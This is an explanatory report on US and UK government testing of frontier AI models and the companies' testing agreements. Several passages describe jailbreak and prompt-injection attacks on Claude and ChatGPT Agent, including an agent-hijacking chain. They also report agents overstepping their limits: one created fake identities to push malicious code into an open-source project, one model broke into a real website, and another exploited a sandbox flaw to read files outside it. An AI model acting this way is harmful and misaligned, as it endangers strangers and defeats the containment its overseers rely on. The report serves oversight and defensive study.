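UK AISI used an attack it had developed against the previous Claude. On the same public collection, the upgraded model complied with 77.8% of requests on the first try and with 97.8% at least once in five tries. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and said this agreed with earlier research on other companies' models.

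An AI model did the American grading, so the result depends on its accuracy. Staff compared its scores with their own on 50 answers. The scores matched exactly on 32 and were within one point on 47, which is close enough to show that the attacks worked but too imprecise to rank them in detail. The staff had also graded by intuition, without first agreeing on written criteria.

Anthropic had the initial findings before it released the model, but whether it changed anything in response is not public. Both reports include a warning not to treat the results as showing whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The testers gave the company their measurements, and the company decided whether to release the model. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its own safety report on o1 but left out their results.

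### Repairing and retesting Claude's filters in 2025

The 2025 work on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was closer to a joint engineering project. It concerned the models' Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's name for filters that detect and block jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). CAISI and UK AISI worked through several versions and continued after release.

Besides access to the model, Anthropic gave the testers details of how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, internal safeguards reports, and the exact rules on which requests the system should block. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, which showed them whether a failed attempt had come close and helped them improve it. An outside attacker normally learns only whether an attempt succeeded. At the busiest times, Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily.

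The testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly protected versions. Anthropic listed the kinds of weakness they found.

| Kind of weakness | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection, in which hidden instructions mislead the system | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works for many harmful requests | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
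| Harmful requests disguised with ciphers or substituted characters | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Disguises designed around Anthropic's particular defenses | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
| A further universal jailbreak, found by software that improves attacks automatically | Was using it to strengthen the safeguards in September 2025 |

The second repair is the most impressive. Blocking one attack is easy but often leaves similar ones working, and Anthropic is unlikely to have rebuilt part of its system over a trivial finding. However, this is the company's own account, and Anthropic did not publish success rates, results from before and after each repair, or which institute found which weakness. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI had provided "in-depth model access", including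 non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but gave no figures.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the companies also gave the government researchers access to training data. Neither company's post mentions this, so the report may be wrong.

### The attack on ChatGPT Agent

CAISI made its best-known finding under the OpenAI agreement by attacking the released version of ChatGPT Agent, which can work on websites where its user has logged in. Early access had already helped CAISI's team understand how the system's parts fit together.

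The two flaws CAISI reported were ordinary software flaws. At first they looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker misleads an AI agent through material the agent reads while working. The combined attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on other websites they had logged in to.

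OpenAI wrote that it fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. It did not publish the number of attempts behind the 50% figure or say whether CAISI tested the fix. Accounts differ on who first thought the flaws were harmless. OpenAI wrote that CAISI did, while CyberScoop attributed the view to OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI's version is probably right, since it was describing its own project and would not have looked better by blaming CAISI for an error that CAISI went on to correct.

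The case supports testing after release as well as before. Testing the model or the website software separately might have missed the attack, because the attack depended on how the two worked together in the finished product. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

OpenAI published more detail about how it fixed and retested safeguards with UK AISI. From May to August 2025, the British team attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the team attacked them again, with meetings about once a week. The team produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding an attack that beat the full system now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding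 one.

For this work OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of new safeguards, and the written reasoning of the AI models it uses as safety monitors. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep working. This shows what a company can provide under a voluntary agreement, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI gave CAISI all of the same access.

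### Short tests, small budgets and changing models

In 2024, the testers complained mainly that they had too little time. They expected users to find better ways of using the models, and of getting around Claude's safeguards, than they had found. They also spent much less on each task than it would have cost to hire a human expert, so the scores may understate what the models could do with a larger budget. The two institutes planned longer tests after release to address some of these limits.

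Money also limits what CAISI can do. IFP, a Washington think tank that argues for more funding, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimated that it would need at least $84 million a year for its AI readiness tasks under the AI Action Plan. That estimate covers much more than pre-release testing. But a small office with seventeen tasks cannot put many people on one model for long, and several companies may want to release models in the same month.

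Testers may also see a different version of a model from the one the public gets. The o1 they tested lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the release, which probably explains why that report has no section on safeguards. It also had the faults in using tools, and the testers warned that a repaired version might score higher. This problem is hard to avoid, because results from an early version may not apply to the product, but waiting for the final model leaves little time to test it or change anything.

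It is difficult to judge how CAISI dealt with these problems in 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but the model evaluations that NIST lists for 2026 are all of Chinese models. Company reports mention some later tests of American models, but CAISI has published no method or full results for any of them.

### When a test reaches real people

Testing became a danger in the summer of 2026. The clearest case happened at UK AISI, under British arrangements, but it involved Anthropic and OpenAI models and the removal of safeguards to measure ability, which American testers also practice.

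UK AISI asked seven models to break into two simulated computer networks. It gave them access to the open internet, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off the companies' filters against cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

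In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and left public messages that later agents found and used. UK AISI found no evidence of lasting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

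The activity began on July 25. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on July 28. They stopped the tests within about an hour.

UK AISI partly blamed its own set-up. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and errors in some instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. UK AISI could not tell whether they understood that they were dealing with real people. These few cases occurred under unusual conditions, so they are weak evidence of how often such behavior would occur elsewhere.

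OpenAI (2026) disclosed a second incident, at a private testing company called Irregular. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. The made-up name of a target in the exercise happened to match a real web address. A model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the test.

The two failures call for different remedies. Irregular needed to make sure that its isolation worked. UK AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, and it decided that testers must now justify such access each time, watch the agents live and limit in advance what they can reach. The drawback of these controls is that an agent that cannot download a tool may fail at something it could do for a real attacker. That seems acceptable in most tests, because the alternative is to run the most capable hacking models, with their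 filters off, where they can harm strangers.

Both companies reviewed their arrangements for outside tests. OpenAI said it would look again at how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests and tightened containment and monitoring. In September, Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. No public explanation links this decision to the July incident. UK AISI may still test the model later, but its findings can no longer affect the release.

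Nothing public suggests a similar incident at CAISI. By December 2026 its successor, CAISSI, had published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation.

### Keeping the questions and the model secret

Deeper testing creates a trust problem for both sides. A company may not want its unreleased model on someone else's computers, and the government may not want to send the company its test questions, particularly if they reveal what officials know about weapons. A company that has seen a test could also train the model to pass it, even by accident.

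CAISI began research on this in March 2026, when it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing across organizations without exposing their data. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organizations will study how to run evaluations when the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential. Ideally, the company would not have to hand over its model or the government its questions, and they would share only the agreed results.

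This method would suit tests with fixed questions and scores better than it would suit the work on Constitutional Classifiers, where the testers succeeded partly because Anthropic showed them how its defenses worked. The agreement is for research and does not commit CAISI to testing frontier models this way. NIST's examples of what it might measure were AI's effects on workers and productivity rather than weapons.

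## What the renegotiation changed

On May 5, 2026, officials disclosed in two short statements that OpenAI and Anthropic had new terms. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), which mainly announced the deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST wrote that CAISI's earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. It repeated the sentence in an emailed bulletin. A spokesperson also told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs". Neither statement gives the date of the renegotiation or lists any changed terms.

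NIST's announcement did not name OpenAI or Anthropic, so the spokesperson's remark helps tie the renegotiation to them. It is also the best public evidence of the form the new terms took. If the parties updated their memoranda of understanding, the agreements probably remained non-binding, as in 2024, with no legal duty to provide access.

Some reporters applied the word "renegotiated" to the wrong companies. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) described a "renegotiated deal" between CAISI and those three companies, none of which had a publicly announced testing agreement to renegotiate. CIO Dive wrote that "terms of the agreement have been updated" without making clear whose agreement it meant. MeriTalk correctly reported that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The mistake could lead readers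 to conclude that Google, Microsoft and xAI had already been working under secret agreements.

### The date of the new terms

The public learned of the renegotiation in 2026, but the parties may have finished it well before then. The new terms reflect the AI Action Plan, so they are almost certainly no older than the plan, which dates from July 2025. CAISI and the two companies could have settled them at any point in the little over nine months between the plan's release and the public disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate memoranda, so they may have signed at different times.

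The one hint of an early date is a note, marked August 2025, at the top of Werner (2024), *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI*, an article about the original agreements on the website of BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems. The note says that CAISI had "reaffirmed its partnerships" with both companies through "new Memoranda of Understanding". That timing would make sense, since the plan was a few weeks old and the first memoranda were a year old.

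But the note gives no source. It describes the new memoranda as giving researchers early access to advanced models, which fits the 2024 memoranda just as well, so whoever wrote it may have confused the two. NIST did not mention new memoranda when it wrote about its work with both companies that September. A reporter could follow up on the note, or someone could use it to file a records request, but it is too weak to establish a date.

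### The two announcements side by side

Without the memoranda themselves, this section compares NIST's announcements of August 2024 and May 2026. The last column of the table classifies the differences. "New" means that the point first became public in May 2026. "Earlier practice" means that the companies or testers were already doing it. "Emphasis" means that NIST chose different words or left something out, which does not show whether the terms changed.

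| | August 2024 | May 2026 | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | Assess frontier capabilities, advance AI security and understand international competition | Emphasis |
| Risks named | "Safety risks", across "a range of risk areas" | National security risks | Emphasis |
| Access | To "major new models", before and after release | Evaluation of models before and after release | Emphasis |
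| Safeguards | No mention of removing them | Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or no safeguards | Earlier practice |
| Feedback | The institute plans to suggest safety improvements to the companies | Information-sharing that leads to "voluntary product improvements" | Earlier practice |
| Foreign partners | The UK AI Safety Institute | None named | Emphasis |
| Other agencies | None named as taking part | Evaluators "from across government" may take part | Earlier practice |
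| Classified testing | Not mentioned | The agreements support it | New |
| Policy basis | Biden's AI order and the companies' voluntary commitments | Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan | New |

Press releases are weak evidence of what two parties have agreed. NIST described the deals in a few hundred words, and its press staff probably chose the parts that suited the policy at the time. The memoranda may contain terms that NIST left out, and some of what it included may not be a term. For example, NIST said that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced safeguards, which describes a common practice but doesn't show that any company has to follow it. In May 2026 NIST was also describing several agreements at once, although their terms may differ.

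NIST's 2024 announcement did not mention that any other agency would take part in the work. Yet under the Commerce Department's memorandum with the Department of Energy from the same month, staff from the national laboratories and nuclear weapons sites "will participate" in joint AI work. Anyone comparing only the 2024 and 2026 press releases would wrongly conclude that other agencies became involved only in 2026.

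### What was new in May 2026

The policy basis is the only difference that NIST expressly connected to the renegotiation. NIST had already credited CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic to the AI Action Plan in September 2025, so the new information was that the agreements' terms now reflected the plan. NIST's description could fit a small change, such as replacing the institute's old name and deleting references to Biden's rescinded order, or a large one, such as rewriting the list of risks that CAISI may test for.

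The addition of classified testing seems to conflict with CAISI's mandate. In its October 2024 memorandum, the Biden White House told the institute to lead unclassified tests and other agencies to run classified ones, with the National Security Agency responsible for cyberattacks and the Energy Department for nuclear risks. In June 2025, the Commerce Department said Lutnick had likewise told CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations". The same phrase is still on the institute's web page under its latest name, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most likely, CAISI arranges access to the models and agencies with secure facilities run the classified tests.

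It isn't certain, however, that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to classified testing. NIST wrote that "the agreements support testing in classified environments" near the end of an announcement about three other companies, and didn't make clear whether it meant only those three agreements or all five. Nextgov/FCW took it to mean the three, and reported that their models "will be tested in classified environments". That is a stronger claim than NIST's, since an agreement can allow for tests that nobody runs.

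NIST also wrote that the agreements "were drafted with the flexibility required" to respond quickly to advances in AI. This may mean that CAISI can now add new kinds of tests without reopening the agreements, which would be sensible when models change every few months. It could also mean that the commitments are vague.

### What only looked new

Testing with reduced safeguards is the clearest example of a practice that predates the renegotiation. Anthropic disclosed it in September 2025, eight months before NIST's announcement. The practice could have begun under the new terms if Anthropic had updated its memorandum by then, but this seems unlikely because the work covered models from the spring of 2025, before the AI Action Plan existed.

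CAISI's feedback had also led to voluntary improvements before the renegotiation, as both companies repaired flaws it reported to them in 2025. Other agencies were already involved too. Experts from the National Security Agency reviewed hacking tests in 2024, and NIST says the TRAINS Taskforce, the group of experts from several agencies that it mentioned in May 2026, dates from November 2024.

NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements differ in emphasis, but it is hard to tell what the differences mean. NIST used the word "safety" throughout the 2024 announcement but not at all in the 2026 one. The 2026 headline includes "national security", a phrase that the 2024 announcement never used. NIST also dropped the word "major" from its description of the models that testers could see. That might mean that the agreements now cover smaller updates, or only that a different person wrote the text.

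NIST has not said whether the updated memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic still provide for British involvement. They may not, but NIST's silence is probably poor evidence of that. In September 2025, months after Lutnick had reorganized the office, NIST wrote that CAISI and UK AISI "continue to work towards" secure AI innovation. Microsoft announced its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI together, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026).

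### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

Neither company appears to have explained publicly how its terms changed. On the day of NIST's announcement, the OpenAI executive Chris Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the company had given the US government early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*, Reuters). OpenAI could have given that access under the original memorandum, so the post doesn't help establish what the new agreement contains.

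MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had by then confirmed it was talking with US officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Those talks also concerned a particular model and did not address the terms of the agreement.

Their silence is a little surprising, since both companies had published long accounts of their work with CAISI the previous September. The new terms may be confidential, or the companies may have thought the changes too minor to announce. They may also not have wanted to draw attention to a revision that the Trump administration had asked for. No public information shows which explanation is right.

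### The case for continuity

The renegotiation can be read as little more than a change of name, since the basic arrangement stayed the same. In 2026, as in 2024, a company let an office inside NIST test its models before and after release, worked with that office on research, received its findings and decided for itself how to respond. The spokesperson who talked to Axios called the partnerships "ongoing", and the word "updated" suggests edits to existing documents.

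Like MacKenzie, FedScoop judged in June 2025 that the renamed office's primary role was "more or less the same". Both wrote long before NIST disclosed any renegotiation, so they support only the narrower claim that the office kept its primary role.

The word "renegotiated" counts against this reading because it suggests more than a change of name, but officials had a reason to use it anyway. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering more oversight of new models. Calling the two Biden-era agreements renegotiated made them part of Trump's own policy when the White House wanted one.

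### The case for a narrowing to national security

Critics of the change can point to the Biden White House's October 2024 memorandum, which called for the institute to test for risks from cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning a model's ability to act without human control. Where appropriate, the tests were also to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. Lutnick's list of "demonstrable risks" kept only the cyber, biological and chemical risks.

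The AI Action Plan went further. According to the House Science Committee, it recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. If CAISI's lawyers rewrote the two memoranda to match these policies, tests for bias would have been among the first things removed. Testers might also have no clear basis for examining a model that was dangerous in some unlisted way, such as by routinely deceiving its users.

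There is less evidence that the actual tests narrowed. Biden signed his memorandum eight weeks after NIST announced the original agreements, so it shows what he wanted tested, not what the companies had accepted. The evaluations the institute published in 2024 focused on hacking, biology and software development. OpenAI said its first year of work with the American testers covered "cyber, chemical-biological, and other national security-relevant domains". That work began under OpenAI's 2024 agreement, when NIST still used the language of safety.

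The plan also allowed for some of the older concerns. The House Science Committee lists research on keeping AI systems under human control among the priorities it set for CAISI. Microsoft wrote that its agreement concerned "large-scale public safety risks" as well as national security, and that it would work with NIST on tests that probe "unexpected behaviors". Microsoft's agreement does not show what terms OpenAI and Anthropic have, but CAISI negotiated all three under the same directives, which evidently did not limit it to weapons and hacking.

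The official language narrowed a great deal, but the testing may have narrowed much less. The most likely loss is in civil rights and privacy, but there is little sign that the institute had used the agreements for testing in those areas.

### The case for wider access and more secrecy

A third possibility is that the government now has more access to the models while the public learns less about the results. In 2024, NIST promised only a framework for receiving access. By 2026 it was describing models without safeguards, evaluators from across the government and classified testing. It also reported that CAISI had evaluated state-of-the-art models that "remain unreleased". NIST did not name them, and they may have been only a few weeks from release. But if a company had decided to keep one for its own use, CAISI's access extends to models not intended for release, which the 2024 wording did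 not clearly cover.

Classified testing would let officials use their secret knowledge of foreign weapons, but the results might be secret too. Outside researchers could not check them. A company's engineers without security clearances might learn that their model had failed but not which answers had alarmed the testers, which would make the model harder to fix.

Under this reading, CAISI could still be testing for fewer kinds of danger than before while examining each more closely, and the May 2026 announcement fits that combination quite well.

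The evidence for greater secrecy is mixed. CAISI went silent about its tests of unreleased American models well before NIST disclosed the new terms, and NIST had never promised to publish results. Biden also called for classified testing before Trump did. His October 2024 memorandum gave the National Security Agency 120 days to develop rapid classified tests for cyber threats and told the Energy Department to complete its initial nuclear and radiological evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it.

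For such tests, Biden's officials told the Energy Department to establish the "technical and legal tooling" for moving companies' private models quickly and securely into its testing facilities, which suggests that no routine way of doing so existed in 2024. If the updated memoranda supply the legal part of that tooling, the renegotiation made classified tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models much easier to carry out, although the idea of such tests was already two years old.

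## What Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the testing program four weeks after a competitor's model alarmed the government. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security vulnerabilities. In the model's system card, the safety report published with it, Anthropic wrote that the "large increase in capabilities" had led it to withhold Mythos from general release. It gave the model only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

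Senior officials soon became involved. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Anthropic wanted to extend access from about 50 companies to 120, and the White House objected on security grounds. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers, which Anthropic denied.

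On Monday, May 4, the New York Times reported that the administration was discussing an executive order on AI oversight. The order would set up a working group of officials and technology executives, and one option was "a formal government review process for new A.I. models". Nextgov/FCW confirmed the discussions on Tuesday, although a White House official called talk of possible orders speculation. NIST announced the three agreements the same day.

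"Formal" does not necessarily mean compulsory. The officials the Times quoted were still weighing several approaches, and the order Trump signed four weeks later made its review voluntary.

### Why the three companies may have signed

Platformer attributed the administration's new interest in testing to the Mythos model. Its columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, contrasted the talk of government review with Vice President Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" a year earlier. The White House's objection to wider access to Mythos supports this explanation, since it shows that officials thought the model was dangerous.

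But Platformer was explaining why the government wanted to review models, and the companies had their own reasons for signing. None of the three appears to have said publicly that Mythos or the possible order influenced its decision. Microsoft cited AI-driven cyberattacks as one risk it wanted to test for, but did not mention Mythos.

The agreements also resulted from instructions CAISI received in 2025. Lutnick told it in June to make voluntary agreements with developers, and a month later the AI Action Plan directed it to test frontier models in partnership with them. Talks with some of these companies may therefore have begun long before April. Four weeks would be quick for three large companies to negotiate access to their most valuable secrets, though CAISI could have sped up the talks by offering terms based on its updated memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. Mythos most likely hastened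 agreements that CAISI already wanted.

A company that expected some form of government review also had a tactical reason to volunteer. It would get to know the testers early and could argue that a voluntary system was working. Aaron Cooper, policy chief of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, supported the voluntary approach, telling Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right body to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis". He was speaking for the software industry in general, so his statement is only indirect evidence of what the three companies thought.

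Signing also carried a risk. Claims Journal pointed out that the AI Action Plan encourages regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing laws to AI. A company that let CAISI test its model could not be sure that only researchers would use the findings.

### Google DeepMind

At the White House in 2023, Google promised external testing, but there is no clear public record of what it gave the US institute before May 2026. NIST called the new agreements "expanded industry collaborations", which could mean that Google had worked with CAISI before, or only that CAISI now had more partners.

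Google's safety documents do little to settle the matter. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four main risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and harmful manipulation of people. It also includes exploratory work on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Google's documents on the model in his newsletter, thezvi, and complained that Google had not named its external testers. He hoped that they included government institutes but saw "nothing to verify that". Google may have named testers elsewhere, so his complaint doesn't rule out that one or both governments had seen the model.

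Google does not seem to have published its own account of the May agreement, so the public has only NIST's general description of planned joint research and evaluations before and after release. Google's first two risk areas, weapons and cyberattacks, clearly fall within CAISI's remit. It is less certain that the other two do, since neither is on Lutnick's list of risks and manipulation has never been prominent in the American tests.

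### Microsoft

Microsoft published by far the most detailed account of the three. It described its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI as new, though it also referred to "new and expanded partnerships" with the two governments. Like Google, it had promised external testing in 2023. It did not name any model it had already shared with either body.

Microsoft said that under the American agreement, government experts will help test its frontier models and assess their safeguards. The company also said it plans to work with NIST to improve the tests by developing shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for adversarial assessments, in which testers try to make a system fail or misuse it.

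A shared framework would define what counts as a failure. A shared dataset would let two teams test different models on the same problems, and a shared workflow would set the steps so that a second team could repeat the test and get a similar result. All three would have helped the 2024 testers, whose methods changed between evaluating Claude and evaluating o1.

Microsoft likened the work to stress-testing a car's airbags, seatbelts and brakes. The comparison is a bit generous, because AI testers are still working out which failures to look for, whereas crash testers know roughly what a crash does to a body. A company that helps design a test it will later take also has a conflict of interest. It may know the dataset well enough to train its model on similar problems, even without meaning to cheat. NIST could reduce this risk by developing the method with companies but keeping the test questions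 private, though Microsoft did not describe any such arrangement.

Microsoft's post did not mention testing before release, models with reduced safeguards, or classified testing, all of which NIST emphasized. Microsoft had no reason to repeat the whole NIST announcement, and probably assumed that readers would see both. But someone who read only Microsoft's post would not learn when the government will test the company's models.

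Microsoft also has reason to want other companies' models tested. Its software runs on a large share of the world's computers, and according to Platformer, the National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products. Better tests of models' hacking ability would give Microsoft earlier warning of what attackers may soon be able to do to its customers.

Under the British agreement, Microsoft and UK AISI will study dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how conversational AI affects people who use it "in sensitive contexts". Microsoft listed nothing similar to the last topic under its American agreement.

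ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Google and xAI had also agreed to British testing. This seems to be a mistake, apparently from combining two announcements. NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while Microsoft announced its own agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. Google or xAI could have a separate arrangement with UK AISI, but neither announcement is evidence of one.

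### xAI and its owner, SpaceX

Of the three companies, Elon Musk's xAI had the weakest record of cooperation. It was not among the seven companies at the White House in July 2023, and in early 2025 it was unusual among large developers in not having signed up to help the US institute. There is no public evidence that it shared an unreleased model with either government before May 2026. Signing was therefore a bigger change of position for xAI than for the other two, but the company does not appear to have explained it, and NIST described all three agreements in the same words.

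SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). It therefore already owned xAI when NIST announced the deal about three months later. xAI's ownership has caused some confusion about who is now responsible for the agreement.

The main change afterwards was the name. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, and by July its AI business was releasing models as SpaceXAI. According to a footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), this is a trading name of XAI LLC. The same legal entity therefore still exists, and a new trading name would not normally end its agreements. XAI LLC presumably signed the agreement, though NIST wrote only "xAI".

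The agreement's reach within SpaceX is less clear. A subsidiary's agreement does not usually bind its parent or sister companies. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 with Cursor, a startup that makes AI tools for programmers. Axios described SpaceX's purchase of Cursor as complete in July 2026, while Quartz (2026) expected the deal to close in the third quarter. If Cursor released a powerful model under its own name, the May agreement might not cover it. The agreement is probably non-binding anyway, so CAISI's access to the model would depend mostly on whether SpaceX's managers wanted to grant it.

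### What CAISI can do with five companies

When CAISI had agreements with only two companies, it could find that a model had a dangerous new ability but could not easily tell how unusual that ability was. Suppose a new Anthropic model breaks into a test network that no earlier model could. If CAISI can run the same test on unreleased models from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, it may learn whether Anthropic's competitors are a month or a year behind. Officials could then estimate how long defenders have to repair their systems before several companies offer the same ability.

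That estimate would also help the government anticipate what foreign adversaries will have, which is the AI Action Plan's main reason for testing American models. CAISI already compares models from different countries. Nextgov/FCW noted that CAISI had examined the Chinese model DeepSeek and found it weak in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. Early access to more American models would let CAISI compare foreign models with more current American ones.

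To compare models from all five companies fairly, CAISI needs more than an agreement with each company. It would have to use the same version of each test and allow every model similar tools, time and numbers of attempts. The companies would also have to supply comparable models, either all with safeguards or all without them. Each company has its own agreement, and no public source shows that all five give CAISI the same access.

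Having agreements with five companies could also help CAISI test safeguards. An attack that works on one company's filters may work on another's, and CAISI can now try it on both. But if CAISI developed the attack using one company's confidential design, using it against a competitor could reveal something about that design. CAISI would need rules for separating general lessons from trade secrets, and it has not published any.

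Wider coverage may also reduce the competitive disadvantage of testing. Suppose, as an invented example, that government tests take two weeks and a repair takes one more. A company that submits alone may release its model three weeks later than it otherwise would, while its competitors face no delay. If all of them submit, the delay is roughly the same for everyone, so no company falls far behind.

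This works only if the companies submit similar models for similar periods. Nothing public requires them to give equal notice, so one company could hand over its model three days before release and another a month before, and both could truthfully say they took part. Developers outside the program also keep the advantage of skipping the test.

CAISI's small staff also limits what it can test, because release dates can coincide. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 to the public on July 9, 2026, the same day OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available, according to Park. To test both models fully before release, CAISI would have needed enough people and computers to run two large evaluations at once.

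When NIST announced the new agreements, Anthropic, one of the group of five, was in two lawsuits over the Defense Department's attempt to label it a supply-chain risk, and the government planned to phase out its tools over six months. Claims Journal suggested that this dispute might complicate any evaluation agreement with the Commerce Department. Anthropic nevertheless kept its agreement with CAISI, which suggests that both sides could keep testing separate from the purchasing dispute.

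### Meta, Amazon and other developers outside

In late June 2026, the New York Times reported that the administration had been pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models for review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, summarized the Times's finding that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed. She noted that this account rested on the newspaper's reporting and that Meta had not confirmed the substance of the emails.

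Meta does not seem to have refused outright. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described "tense negotiations" between Meta's policy staff and the Commerce Department. The headline *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) suggests that the talks were close to success, although it gives no date for signing.

No Meta agreement appears to have been announced by early December. NIST publicized the other five companies' participation and would have had good reason to publicize Meta's, so Meta probably had not signed, though it may have done so quietly.

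Meta's reasons for holding back are unknown. It may have objected to particular terms, such as access to models without safeguards. Platformer reported that critics of government review feared officials would use it to block models they considered "woke" or to extract favors, and Meta may have shared that broader worry. Its absence matters partly because it has often let the public download its models, and testing before release is especially valuable for such models.

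Amazon's status is unclear. It made the White House commitments in 2023, but NIST did not name it in either the 2024 or the 2026 announcement. The Times called Meta the only major developer without an agreement, so either it did not count Amazon as a major developer or Amazon had an unannounced agreement. The first seems more likely. There is no clear sign that any other American developer had signed since May.

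### What the companies' model reports disclose

If the May agreements changed how companies release models, the companies' model reports might show it. A useful disclosure would identify which model CAISI tested, when, what it tested for and what it found. Companies already publish similar information about some other testers. For example, Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that UK AISI tested the model's hacking ability on simulated networks.

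Anthropic is vaguer about a finding in its card for Mythos 5.1, which it released in September. Anthropic wrote that during external testing "a partner" saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The partner was probably not UK AISI, which Anthropic had excluded from testing that model before release, but this is not evidence that it was CAISI.

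OpenAI took a similar approach in its September card for GPT-6 Astra. It credited "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" with helping to show that the model resists attack better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, without attributing any finding to the US government.

The table covers a recent document from each of the five companies, though not always the newest. "Not established" means it is unclear whether the US body tested the model. "Silent" means the company does not address the point in the place indicated.

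| Company and document | Tested by the US body? | Before release? | Subject and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card, September 2026 | Not established | Not established | No result attributed to the US body in OpenAI's summary of jailbreak testing |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 system card, September 2026 | Not established | Not established | Sandbox flaw found by an outside partner, not named in the summary |
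| Google, Gemini 3 Pro safety report, November 2025 | Not established; predates the agreement | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft, announcement of its agreements, May 2026 | Testing planned, but no model named | Silent | National security and public safety risks; no results yet |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 model card, August 2026 | Silent in the contents list | Silent in the contents list | Silent in the contents list |

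None of these documents is good evidence that signing changed a company's practice. Google's is too old, and Microsoft's only describes plans. For OpenAI and Anthropic, a CAISI test in 2026 would continue what they were already doing.

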